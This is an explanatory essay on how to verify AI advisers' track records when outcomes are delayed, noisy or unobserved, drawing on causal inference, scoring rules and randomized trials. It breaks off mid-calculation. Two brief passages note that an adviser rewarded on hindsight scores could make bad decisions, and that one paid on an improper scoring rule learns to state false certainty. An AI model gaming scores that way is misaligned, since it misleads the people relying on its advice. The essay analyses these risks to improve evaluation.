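# Verifying AI track records on practical advice with delayed, noisy or unobserved outcomes

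## Why practical advice is hard to score

People ask AI systems which treatment to accept, which job to take, where to put their savings and which policy a government should adopt. Whether they should rely on the answers depends largely on the system's track record, meaning its past advice or forecasts and their results. A weather forecaster can build a track record with little effort because people can see the next day whether it rained. A track record is harder to build for advice on jobs or investments, and researchers have to assemble one from whatever they can measure.

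A hypothetical accountant, Ruth, has two job offers. Job a is a senior post at a hospital. Job b is at a young software company, with lower pay and a share of the business. Without advice, she would take b. She describes both offers, her savings and her family to an AI system, which recommends a, and she takes a. Delay, noise and a missing counterfactual make it hard to find out whether the advice was good.

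Ruth's result is delayed because she wants security, a rising income and evenings at home, and it takes five or ten years to tell whether a job provides them. In her first month she can report little more than whether she likes the office. By the time her result is known, the developer will probably have replaced the model that advised her, perhaps several times, and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the same problem in insurance, where a system decides today whether a claim needs a specialist, but the information that would show whether it decided well arrives over months or years.

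Outcomes are noisy because they depend partly on luck. The hospital may lose its funding in Ruth's second year, or the software company may win a contract that nobody foresaw. In Helzner's insurance case, a claim that looks routine on all the available evidence can still become expensive, while one that the system mishandled can settle without trouble. An evaluator who marks each decision right or wrong by its result is therefore partly scoring luck. Helzner proposes checking the procedure instead, by testing whether a system's choices respond to changes in the probabilities and the stakes as a stated standard, such as maximizing expected utility, requires. This check is attractive because it needs no outcomes, but that also means a system that consistently overestimated how often young companies fail could pass it and still give Ruth bad advice.

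The counterfactual is what would have happened if Ruth had taken the other job. Suppose she is content at the hospital after five years. Had she joined the software company, she might be happier, or she might be out of work. Waiting solves the problem of delay, and a large number of cases averages out noise, but neither shows how her life would have gone at the software company.

### Two potential outcomes, one observation

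Statisticians have a notation for this. Let Y(a) be Ruth's result if she takes job a and Y(b) her result if she takes job b, each on some agreed scale, say her contentment out of ten after five years. Both numbers belong to her before she chooses, and statisticians call them her potential outcomes. The effect of taking a rather than b is the difference

Y(a) − Y(b).

She takes option a and five years later reports a 7, so Y(a) = 7. Y(b) is unobserved, so nobody can calculate the difference between the two. Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, which built on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. Holland's example is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Nobody can observe the score that child would have had at the end of the same year on the standard programme.

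According to Holland, there are two general ways around the problem, and each depends on assumptions that no one can test. The first is to assume that things stay the same. A person who flicks a light switch feels sure of having seen both outcomes, because the room was dark a second ago and would presumably have stayed dark. Ruth could compare two years at the software company with two later years at the hospital only if her result at the hospital did not depend on when she started there, and if the years at the software company had not changed her. Neither condition is plausible for a career. She would arrive at the hospital older, with different skills, and the senior post might have gone to someone else.

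The other way is to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on Ruth. If some people take a and others take b, the first group provides information about the average of Y(a) and the second about the average of Y(b). The difference between those averages is the average effect. Whether the estimate is reliable depends on how people came to be in one group or the other.

### Better than deciding alone

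The value of advice to a person is the result of the recommended option minus the result of the option they would have chosen alone. If Ruth would have taken the hospital job anyway, the recommendation changed nothing, however much better it turned out than the other job. The invented figures below cover Ruth and three other people with the same two offers. The AI recommends job a to all four, and all four take it.

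| Person | Y(a), observed | Y(b), never observed | Own choice without advice | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 5 | b | +2 |
| Sam | 8 | 6 | a | 0 |
| Lena | 4 | 2 | b | +2 |
| Omar | 7 | 9 | b | −2 |

An observer who sees only the results would count three successes and one failure for the AI. Lena would be counted as the failure, though she gained as much from the advice as Ruth did. Sam has the best result but gained nothing from the advice. Omar got the same result as Ruth, but the advice lowered his by two points.

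Philosophers of authority have long made the same comparison. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" (*The Problem of Authority*). His answer was the normal justification thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the thesis holds that the normal way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the second person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Ruth's reasons are her income, her security and her evenings. On this view, the AI's recommendation has authority over her if following it would serve those reasons better than deciding alone.

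So the standard depends on the person. An AI whose recommendations succeed 60% of the time meets it for someone who would succeed 55% of the time alone, but not for a careers counsellor who would succeed 65% of the time. No single track record can settle whether the AI meets the standard for both of them. The advice also has to be judged by the person's own reasons. A system that raises Ruth's salary but takes away evenings she cares about more has not served her, even if a salary survey would show a gain.

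Raz was writing about authority, chiefly that of states, and his thesis fits advice imperfectly. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a financial adviser can satisfy the thesis without having any right to a client's obedience. A client who ignores good investment instructions may be foolish, but owes the adviser no explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz replied that a duty to follow directives need not come with a right to demand obedience. He also recognized a further condition, independence, under which it is sometimes more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Choosing a present for a parent is one case. Choosing a career may be another, at least in part, and if so, Ruth would not be obliged to follow the AI's recommendation even if its track record were perfect. The thesis still supplies the right comparison for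 scoring, even if it implies only that she would do well to listen.

Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority meets these conditions, since otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". A track record is the ordinary way of knowing this. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that people can meet the requirement, partly because it may be vague whether a person has conformed better to her reasons at all. This is a real difficulty for advice about jobs. If Ruth's salary goes up but she loses her free evenings, someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other before scoring the advice, and the score will depend on that decision.

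Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses the "track-record" argument, which goes back to Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an adviser reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasoning with the adviser's verdict, because mixing the two lowers accuracy. Suppose Ruth would succeed 60% of the time by following the AI and 55% of the time alone. If she overrules it at random in half the cases where they disagree, she succeeds 57.5% of the time. But people do not overrule advice at random. Ruth may know that the hospital's finance director is about to leave, which she never told the AI. Lange therefore prefers deference with exceptions. A user should hold back when the question lies outside the domain in which others have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or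 when the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. Lange also concludes that few current systems easily qualify for deference, which requires sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close, but a general assistant advising Ruth on her career has much less of a validated record.

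A longer record does not help if it shows only what people chose, how that turned out, and what the AI would have recommended. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a long series of decisions in which a decision-maker chooses, an adviser recommends, and an outside observer sees only the result of the chosen option. If both name the option that looks best to them, the observer cannot determine from the data whether following the adviser would have gone better, however long the series runs. Following the adviser could change the result only when the two disagree, and in those cases the observer never sees the result of the adviser's option.

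Babichenko also studies what happens when both sides care only about winning the comparison, as a government and an opposition might. If they commit to their choices simultaneously, a scoring method exists that identifies the better-informed side in the long run. If one side can react to the other, no scoring method of this type works in general. Even when they commit simultaneously, if there are two options, no such method can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the benefit that the best decisions would bring, and a coin flip already secures half. These theorems describe an extreme case, since few advisers care only about their score, but they suggest that rewarding an AI for how its decisions look afterwards could lead it to make bad decisions.

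### The price of noise

Suppose an evaluator could observe everything except luck, and a job choice counts as a success if the person is still content with it two years later. If the AI's choices succeed 60% of the time and people's own choices succeed 55% of the time, how many cases would the evaluator need to detect the difference?

With 100 cases on each side, the worse chooser will do at least as well as the better one in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. To design a more reliable comparison, the evaluator first has to choose two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none. Statistical power, usually 80%, is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

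A single success-or-failure case with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the success rate over n cases has variance p(1 − p)/n. The difference between two success rates, each over n cases, has a variance equal to the sum of the two, and the square root of that sum is its standard error, the typical size of the error that luck introduces. For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. So the true difference has to equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula that the consultancy Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* uses:

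n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

That is 1,530 cases in each group, or 3,060 in all. The slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 1,534 per group, so the choice of formula makes little difference. With 50 cases in each group, the power would be about 8%, so the study would very probably find no significant difference, and readers might wrongly conclude that the AI's advice was no better than people's own judgment.

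Because the sample size formula divides by the square of the expected effect, halving the effect quadruples the sample, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes. If an AI succeeded 60% of the time and people succeeded 50% of the time, the evaluator would need about 385 cases per group. If people succeeded 57.5% of the time, the evaluator would need about 6,080. Delay increases the number to enrol, because people move house and stop answering letters. If 30% of participants drop out before the two years are up, the evaluator has to enrol nearly 2,190 per group to end with 1,530. The people who drop out may well be the ones whose jobs disappointed them.

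The study can be smaller if it includes only people who would choose differently from the AI. Suppose the AI and the person would pick the same job in four cases out of five. Those cases add only noise, and the whole five-point advantage comes from the remaining fifth, where the AI's choice must be ahead by 25 points. A study of that fifth needs only about 60 people per group. To find them, the evaluator would have to ask about 600 people what they intended to do before showing them any advice, which is still far fewer than 3,060.

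### Randomized trials

A randomized trial is the most direct way to supply the missing counterfactual. Chance decides who receives the advice, so the groups differ only by luck and by the advice. The group without advice therefore shows, on average, what the advised group would have done without it and how they would have fared. Without randomization, an evaluator would be comparing people who consult an AI about their careers with people who do not, and they may differ in age, ambition, savings and much else. In the trial, some advised people take jobs they would otherwise have turned down, which is the evidence Babichenko's observer lacks.

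The calculation is a subtraction. If 918 of 1,530 people with advice succeed, and 842 of 1,530 without it, the estimated effect of the advice is

918/1,530 − 842/1,530 = 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05,

or five more successes per hundred people. The comparison with people's own judgment comes built in, since the group without advice is using its own judgment.

The trial gives only an average. A gain of five points could mean that the AI helped 15 people in a hundred and harmed ten, and the trial will not show which group Ruth belongs to. It also measures the effect of offering advice, which people can ignore. Subtracting one group's result from the other's assumes that one person's result does not depend on the advice other people get. That is probably safe in a trial with 1,530 advised people spread over a whole country. But if millions of accountants asked the same system and it advised them all to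 work in hospitals, there would not be enough senior posts. A trial also does not shorten the wait for an outcome that takes ten years.

### Scoring probabilities

An AI adviser can also state probabilities, such as a 70% chance that Ruth will still be content at the hospital in two years. Researchers can score such a forecast when the question resolves, meaning that it receives its official answer, and can collect thousands of forecasts on questions that resolve sooner than Ruth's.

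The simplest thing to check is calibration, the property that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. If the AI has given 200 people a 70% chance and 140 of them turn out content, then

140/200 = 0.70,

and it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration matters to Ruth because she may want to weigh a 70% chance of contentment against the salary. But it is a low bar. If 60% of all people who change jobs end up content, a system that answers "60%" to everyone, about every job, is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between two offers.

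The Brier score catches the difference. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70% the score is

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Ruth is content, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if she is not.

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25 whatever happens, and the system that tells everyone "60%" averages 0.24. A system that can tell good matches from bad ones might give half the people 90% and the other half 30%. If it is right about both groups, it is as well calibrated as the system that tells everyone "60%", but it averages 0.15.

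The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose the AI's real estimate is q but it states p. By its own lights it expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the noise in the event itself, which no forecast can reduce. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating something other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. With a real estimate of 70%, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the honest 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a false 100% only 0.30, so an adviser trained or paid on that rule would learn to sound certain.

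Scores are noisy even under a proper scoring rule. If two systems forecast the same questions, each with a true chance of 60%, and one always forecasts 60% while the other forecasts 55%, their expected Brier scores differ by 0.05², or 0.0025. Detecting that gap with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 3,000 questions. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.15 on easy questions may reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions. Comparing forecasters also has a theoretical advantage. In the research on testing experts that Babichenko reviews, no test of a single forecaster could, under general conditions, distinguish one who knows the true probabilities from a clever one who knows nothing, but tests that compare two forecasters can identify the better informed.

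A good Brier score doesn't make up for the missing outcome of job b either. The AI could give Ruth a 70% chance of being content at the hospital and a 50% chance at the software company. If she takes the hospital job, only the hospital forecast can ever be checked, even though her choice depended on the difference between the two.

### What researchers measure instead

Few studies can follow thousands of people for a decade, so researchers use a proxy, something they can measure now in place of the outcome that matters. They have used participants' own reports of well-being for advice on health, careers and relationships, treatment quality for advice to clinicians, and revenue and profit for advice to small businesses. Treatment quality is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome such as survival. Studies of bail recommendations use the conduct of defendants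 whom judges released. Their data therefore have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for cases in which a decision-maker chose a particular option.

A country cannot both adopt a policy and reject it, so evaluators of policy advice see the outcome of only one option. They can use a proxy such as the price in a conditional market, where traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a given policy and get their money back if it does not. Forecasting benchmarks replace the questions people ask with questions that resolve soon. Other tests use experiments whose results the researchers already have, or simulated worlds in which they can run both options. For outcomes that are decades away, some researchers score a forecast by its agreement with other forecasts. Others ask people later whether the advice was good, which risks outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision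 by how it turned out.

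## A randomized trial of AI advice on health, careers and relationships

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a randomized trial of everyday AI advice, using participants' own reports of how they felt as the proxy. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) published the results in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions that steered them towards a particular problem. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine types of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used AI models.

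Eight of the nine versions of the conversation were about the participant's problem. These eight differed in whether the model had instructions that stressed safety, whether it had to suggest concrete actions, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked to the model about a hobby or interest. Everyone filled in questionnaires about their mood and health before and after the conversation. About 95% filled them in again two to three weeks later, and dropout rates were similar across all nine versions.

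The control group gives a reasonable estimate of how people would have fared without the AI's advice, because its members had also picked a problem and answered questions about it. But they too had 20 minutes of friendly conversation with the model, which made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange about their hobbies. The trial therefore compares advice about a problem with a chat about hobbies, and cannot show whether the advice was better than no conversation.

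### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 22 percentage points, which means the true difference has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the researchers' statistical model. The rate was 77.7% when the model could see personal details and 73.6% when it could not. In a separate analysis by topic, 73.0% of people who had discussed their health said they had followed the advice, compared with 64.8% of those who had discussed their careers.

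Luettgau and colleagues measured the severity of participants' problems by combining participants' own ratings with ratings that a language model made from the transcripts. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the AI's advice. People with very severe problems were the least likely, but 62% of them still said they had done what it suggested. The rate also stayed above 60% when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. The researchers find this worrying because it suggests that users do not rely on the AI less when a mistake would do them more harm.

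These rates depend on participants' memory and honesty, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The rates also don't measure how often the AI changed anyone's mind, since a man who had already decided to see his doctor counts as having followed advice to see one.

### The effect on well-being

The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items, covering topics such as depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, social life and feelings about work, into a single well-being score. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of about 1, so a difference of 0.1 is small. The table shows how much more one group's score changed from before the conversation than another's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

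| Comparison | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice using personal details against hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed against did not follow, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed against did not follow, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

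Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later the difference had disappeared, and both groups felt roughly as they had at the start. The upper end of the interval for the difference is only 0.04, which is fairly good evidence against a large average benefit on this measure. At the follow-up, people whose advice drew on personal details did slightly better, by 0.05, than people whose advice did not, but no better than people who had discussed a hobby.

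The last two rows of the table don't prove that the advice worked for those who took it, because chance did not decide who followed it. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestion was. The hobby group supports this reading, since its members gained at least as much from following tips about their hobbies as the others did from following advice about their problems.

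The trial found no sign of harm either. In every group, about 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety. But participants never saw GPT-4o's unfiltered advice, because a second model checked each message and made GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. On later review, 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The filter had learned from examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, whose agreement with one another ranged from slight to fair despite detailed grading rules. The researchers later dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples. The low rate of harmful advice therefore depends on a standard that the professionals applied rather differently from one another.

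### What an average over three weeks can miss

The trial measured the average effect of a conversation, which, as in any randomized trial, can hide gains and losses to individuals. Suppose the advice changed what one participant in ten did, and each of those people gained 0.4 on the well-being score, which would be a substantial improvement. The average gain would be

0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04,

which is still inside the interval. If half of those people had lost 0.4 instead, the average would have been zero. Nobody checked whether a participant whom the AI told to leave her job would have been better off staying.

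Self-reported well-being has advantages as a proxy. People know better than anyone else how they feel, and the measure does not replace what they care about with a convenient number such as salary. Over a few weeks, though, it changes very little. In the UK trial, participants' scores at any two of the three measurements had a correlation of at least 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), so people who were doing well at the start were nearly always doing well at the end. Advice on sleep might affect well-being in that time, but career advice probably would not, since Ruth's notice period alone could outlast the follow-up. Some good advice, such as to give up smoking, also makes people feel worse at first.

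Most participants brought fairly minor problems, and each had a single conversation with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Much stronger models have appeared since. The result is therefore weak evidence about the advice people get from AI now, but it gives no reason to think a stronger model's advice would be easier to score.

### A longer trial among women in distress

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) followed participants for six months and found a much larger benefit. They used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and an AI chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. This therapy teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood.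 The other half had to wait six months for the app.

Access to the app improved mental health by an average of 0.29 standard deviations across surveys at one, two and six months. The gain was about 0.30 in the first two surveys and 0.25 in the last. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Women with access also missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week and were 3 percentage points more likely to have a job.

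The gains lasted even though the share of women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 10% in the last. After three months, the researchers randomly chose which women in the treatment group would keep full access for another three. Those who kept it used the app 39% more in total but were no better off at the end. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early on and kept them. If so, a developer who judges an advice app by how long people keep using it could badly underrate it.

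The UK and Mexican trials differed in several ways, so no one can be sure which difference explains the gap. The Mexican women spent an average of 242 minutes on the app, about twelve times as long as the UK conversation, but time alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a general-purpose model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or 100 to 200 minutes in all. They were randomly assigned to talk about either personal and emotional matters or politics. Those who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11).

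The control groups also differed. The women without the app got nothing comparable to a friendly chat from the researchers, which may have made the app look better. Kirk and colleagues also studied a separate group who had only one conversation in the whole month. At the end, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters every weekday. People were not randomly assigned between the studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others, but it suggests that a month of such conversations with a general-purpose model does little for emotional health, even compared with almost no contact.

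The more likely reasons are who the participants were and what the app was for. The Mexican women were in distress and had room to improve, and those with the worst mental health at the start gained the most. The app taught them techniques from an established therapy. It was also designed to improve what the questionnaires measured, whereas advice about a job or a marriage has other aims and affects mental health scores only indirectly and late. The Mexican result is good evidence that the app helps women like these, but it is little evidence that a general assistant can tell someone which job to take.

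The women knew whether they had the app, so they might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To test this, Angelucci and colleagues told a randomly chosen subset of participants what the study expected to find, which did not increase the measured effect. The effect was also no larger among women who were more inclined to give socially desirable answers. A desire to please the researchers is therefore an unlikely explanation, though some of the women may still have felt better partly because they expected the app to help.

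### A coin as the adviser

Neither trial isolates the effect of taking one option instead of another. The economist Steven Levitt found a way to do this for decisions as large as leaving a job or a partner. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people who could not make up their minds. A visitor picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and the site tossed a virtual coin. In most cases heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant changing nothing for at least that long. In about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

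Surprisingly many people followed the coin toss. After two months, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails. Levitt had asked outsiders to rate how important each type of decision was, and the gap was 11 points for the important ones and about 6 points for quitting a job.

A coin knows nothing about anyone's job or marriage, and that is why its advice is so informative. Before the toss, the people who will get heads are the same, apart from luck, as the people who will get tails. Take 1,000 people with important decisions who got heads and 1,000 who got tails. Levitt's estimates imply that six months later about 112 more people in the heads group had made the change, and that the heads group's happiness, which each person rated on a ten-point scale, added up to about 241 points more. If the coin affected happiness only through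 what people did, and nobody did the opposite of what it said out of defiance, the whole difference must come from those 112 people. Their average gain from making the change was

241 / 112 ≈ 2.15 points.

(Levitt's article also describes the scale as having seven points, but the average answer at six months, across all decisions, was 7.06.)

The standard error of this estimate is 0.65, so the gain could plausibly be between 0.9 and 3.4 points. A simple comparison of people who made a change with people who did not gives a gain of 1.0 points, but that figure also reflects other differences between the two groups. For example, those who made a change were younger and less likely to be married. Randomizing by coin toss removes those differences, but the resulting estimate applies only to people undecided enough for a coin toss to sway them.

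People torn between two options should, on average, be about equally happy with either if they have weighed them well. For big decisions, Levitt's participants were happier if they made the change, and he concludes that people may be too cautious about such decisions. For smaller decisions, such as whether to go on a diet or dye one's hair, he found no clear effect on happiness.

The UK researchers stopped after three weeks, which may have been too soon to detect a gain in happiness. For important decisions, Levitt's estimate of the effect on happiness after two months was only 0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.50, so the effect could easily have been zero. If he had stopped then, he would have had no good evidence that the changes made people happier. Both of his estimates are imprecise, though, so this is only a reason to be suspicious of short follow-ups.

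The method also becomes unreliable when few people follow the coin toss. For quitting a job, the estimated gain at six months is 5.2 points, with an interval from about 0.7 to 9.7, nearly the whole ten-point scale. For moving house, the coin toss changed the share of people who had moved after two months by less than half a percentage point. Dividing by that small difference produced an estimated gain of 56 points, with a standard error of 451.

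### Who tossed the coin, and who replied

Levitt's participants were unusual. Many were young, male and highly educated, most had found the site through *Freakonomics*, the media brand that grew out of his popular economics books, and all were willing to consider letting a coin decide. The comparison between heads and tails is still valid because both groups were unusual in the same way, but the result applies to a narrower range of people. Levitt thinks his participants obeyed the coin more than most people would. They might also be unusually slow to make changes they obviously need, and so gain more than others from a push. Levitt answers that the gains should then have appeared within two months, but this is not very convincing, since a sensible change can take longer than that to show its benefits.

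A more serious worry is that many participants never replied. Of those who had not named a friend for Levitt to contact, 58% completed at least one of the two surveys. At six months, 75% of participants whose friends said they had obeyed the coin replied, against 68% of those whose friends said they had not. Levitt estimates that this difference in response rates may account for 25–30% of the coin's measured influence on important decisions at six months.

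Missing replies would distort the happiness result most if happy people replied more often after heads and unhappy people replied more often after tails. Levitt found no such pattern. At six months, the happier participants replied 77% of the time after heads and 75% after tails, and the less happy ones 66% and 63%. But these percentages come from groups of only about 100 to 150 people, and average happiness differed by about a quarter of a point between heads and tails. An imbalance in replies too small for this check to detect could explain a good part of that difference.

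People may also convince themselves that a painful decision was right. If they did, their friends should have seen less improvement than they reported. Among the 323 participants for whom Levitt had both reports at six months, those who had made an important change rated themselves 1.3 points happier than those who had not, and their friends put the gap at 1.4. This is good evidence that the participants weren't just deceiving themselves, although they may also have acted happier than they were around their friends. But it supports only the simple comparison, not the one based on the coin, because the coin estimates from this smaller sample were too imprecise to be useful.

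### Testing an AI with a coin

Levitt's result shows why testing an AI adviser against no advice can mislead. A system that told every undecided person to make the change would have done well among his participants without using any information about them. To show that an AI has judgment, an evaluator would have to show that it does better than a coin flip or a rule such as "always change".

Levitt's method could be adapted to test AI advice. Suppose an accountant has the same two job offers as Ruth but, unlike Ruth, finds them equally good. The AI records which job it would recommend, without telling her, and a coin toss then decides which job the study recommends to her. Across many such people, the study recommends the AI's choice about half the time. If those people end up better off than the people who were recommended the other job, the AI was picking the better jobs. The evaluator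 would then have results for both the options the AI favoured and the ones it rejected, which an ordinary track record never contains.

If the coin flip changes what only 11 people in 100 do, a five-point advantage for the AI's choices shrinks to about half a point in the data, and the study would need more than 120,000 people per group instead of 1,530. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but few academic groups could. The study would also cover only close calls, which leaves out the cases where the AI's advice would be most valuable. When the AI sees a strong reason to prefer one job, for example because the other employer is about to go bankrupt, it would be unethical for researchers to choose the recommendation by coin flip.

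## AI advice to clinicians in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Patients with a fever or a cough usually get better or worse within two weeks, so evaluators can see the results of medical advice much sooner than those of career advice. Doctors also share standards for judging each other's decisions, so they can grade a treatment before they know how the patient fared. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted both kinds of test on the same AI tool. Physicians graded the clinics' notes and found clearly fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. Researchers then counted failed treatments in a randomized trial but could not tell whether patients had benefited.

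The tool, AI Consult, advises clinical officers but leaves every decision to them. These officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship, and they provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the entries, without the patient's name, and instructions that summarize local guidelines. The model returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns, yellow marks a comment that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

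### What the graders found

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. (Its counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.) Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. Physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes alone. The 108 graders, 29 of them from Kenya, did not know the study concerned an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table gives the results from March onwards, after a month in which officers got used to the tool.

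| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

The error rates can be calculated from the last column. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the rate fell from about 35% to 29%. By the same arithmetic, officers with the tool made what the graders considered a meaningful treatment error in about 49% of visits, down from 57%.

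Officers were randomly assigned to have the tool or not, so this is good evidence that it changed what they wrote. It is less certain that the care changed as much. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who asked about a patient's allergies but never wrote down the answer could get a better grade just by recording it, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where this would matter most. But better record-keeping cannot explain all of the improvement, since the graders also found fewer wrong medicines.

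Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits and often disagreed about whether an error was present. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not know which officers had the tool, so their disagreements should not have favoured either group, but the grade for any single visit is not very reliable. Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the notes. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. The researchers suspect that these officers had been revising their notes to get better feedback from one language model, which would also raise the grades given by another. This is a reason to be careful with AI graders. The study as a whole also calls for some caution, because OpenAI funded it, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

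In the first month, officers often ignored the tool's warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The improvement in grades is therefore the combined effect of GPT-4o and Penda's efforts to get officers to act on the tool's warnings.

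Penda's staff also called patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### The trial

The randomized trial began four days after the quality study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomized officers instead of patients because an officer who had the tool for one patient might remember its advice when treating the next.

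The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level facility, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians from a panel of six, who also did not know, then judged each reported event. This outcome therefore also depended on expert judgment, but the experts judged what happened to the patient after the visit.

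Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group, or 2.2%, and for 94 of the 4,654 in the control group, or 2.0%. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, so the ratio between the groups' odds was

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08.

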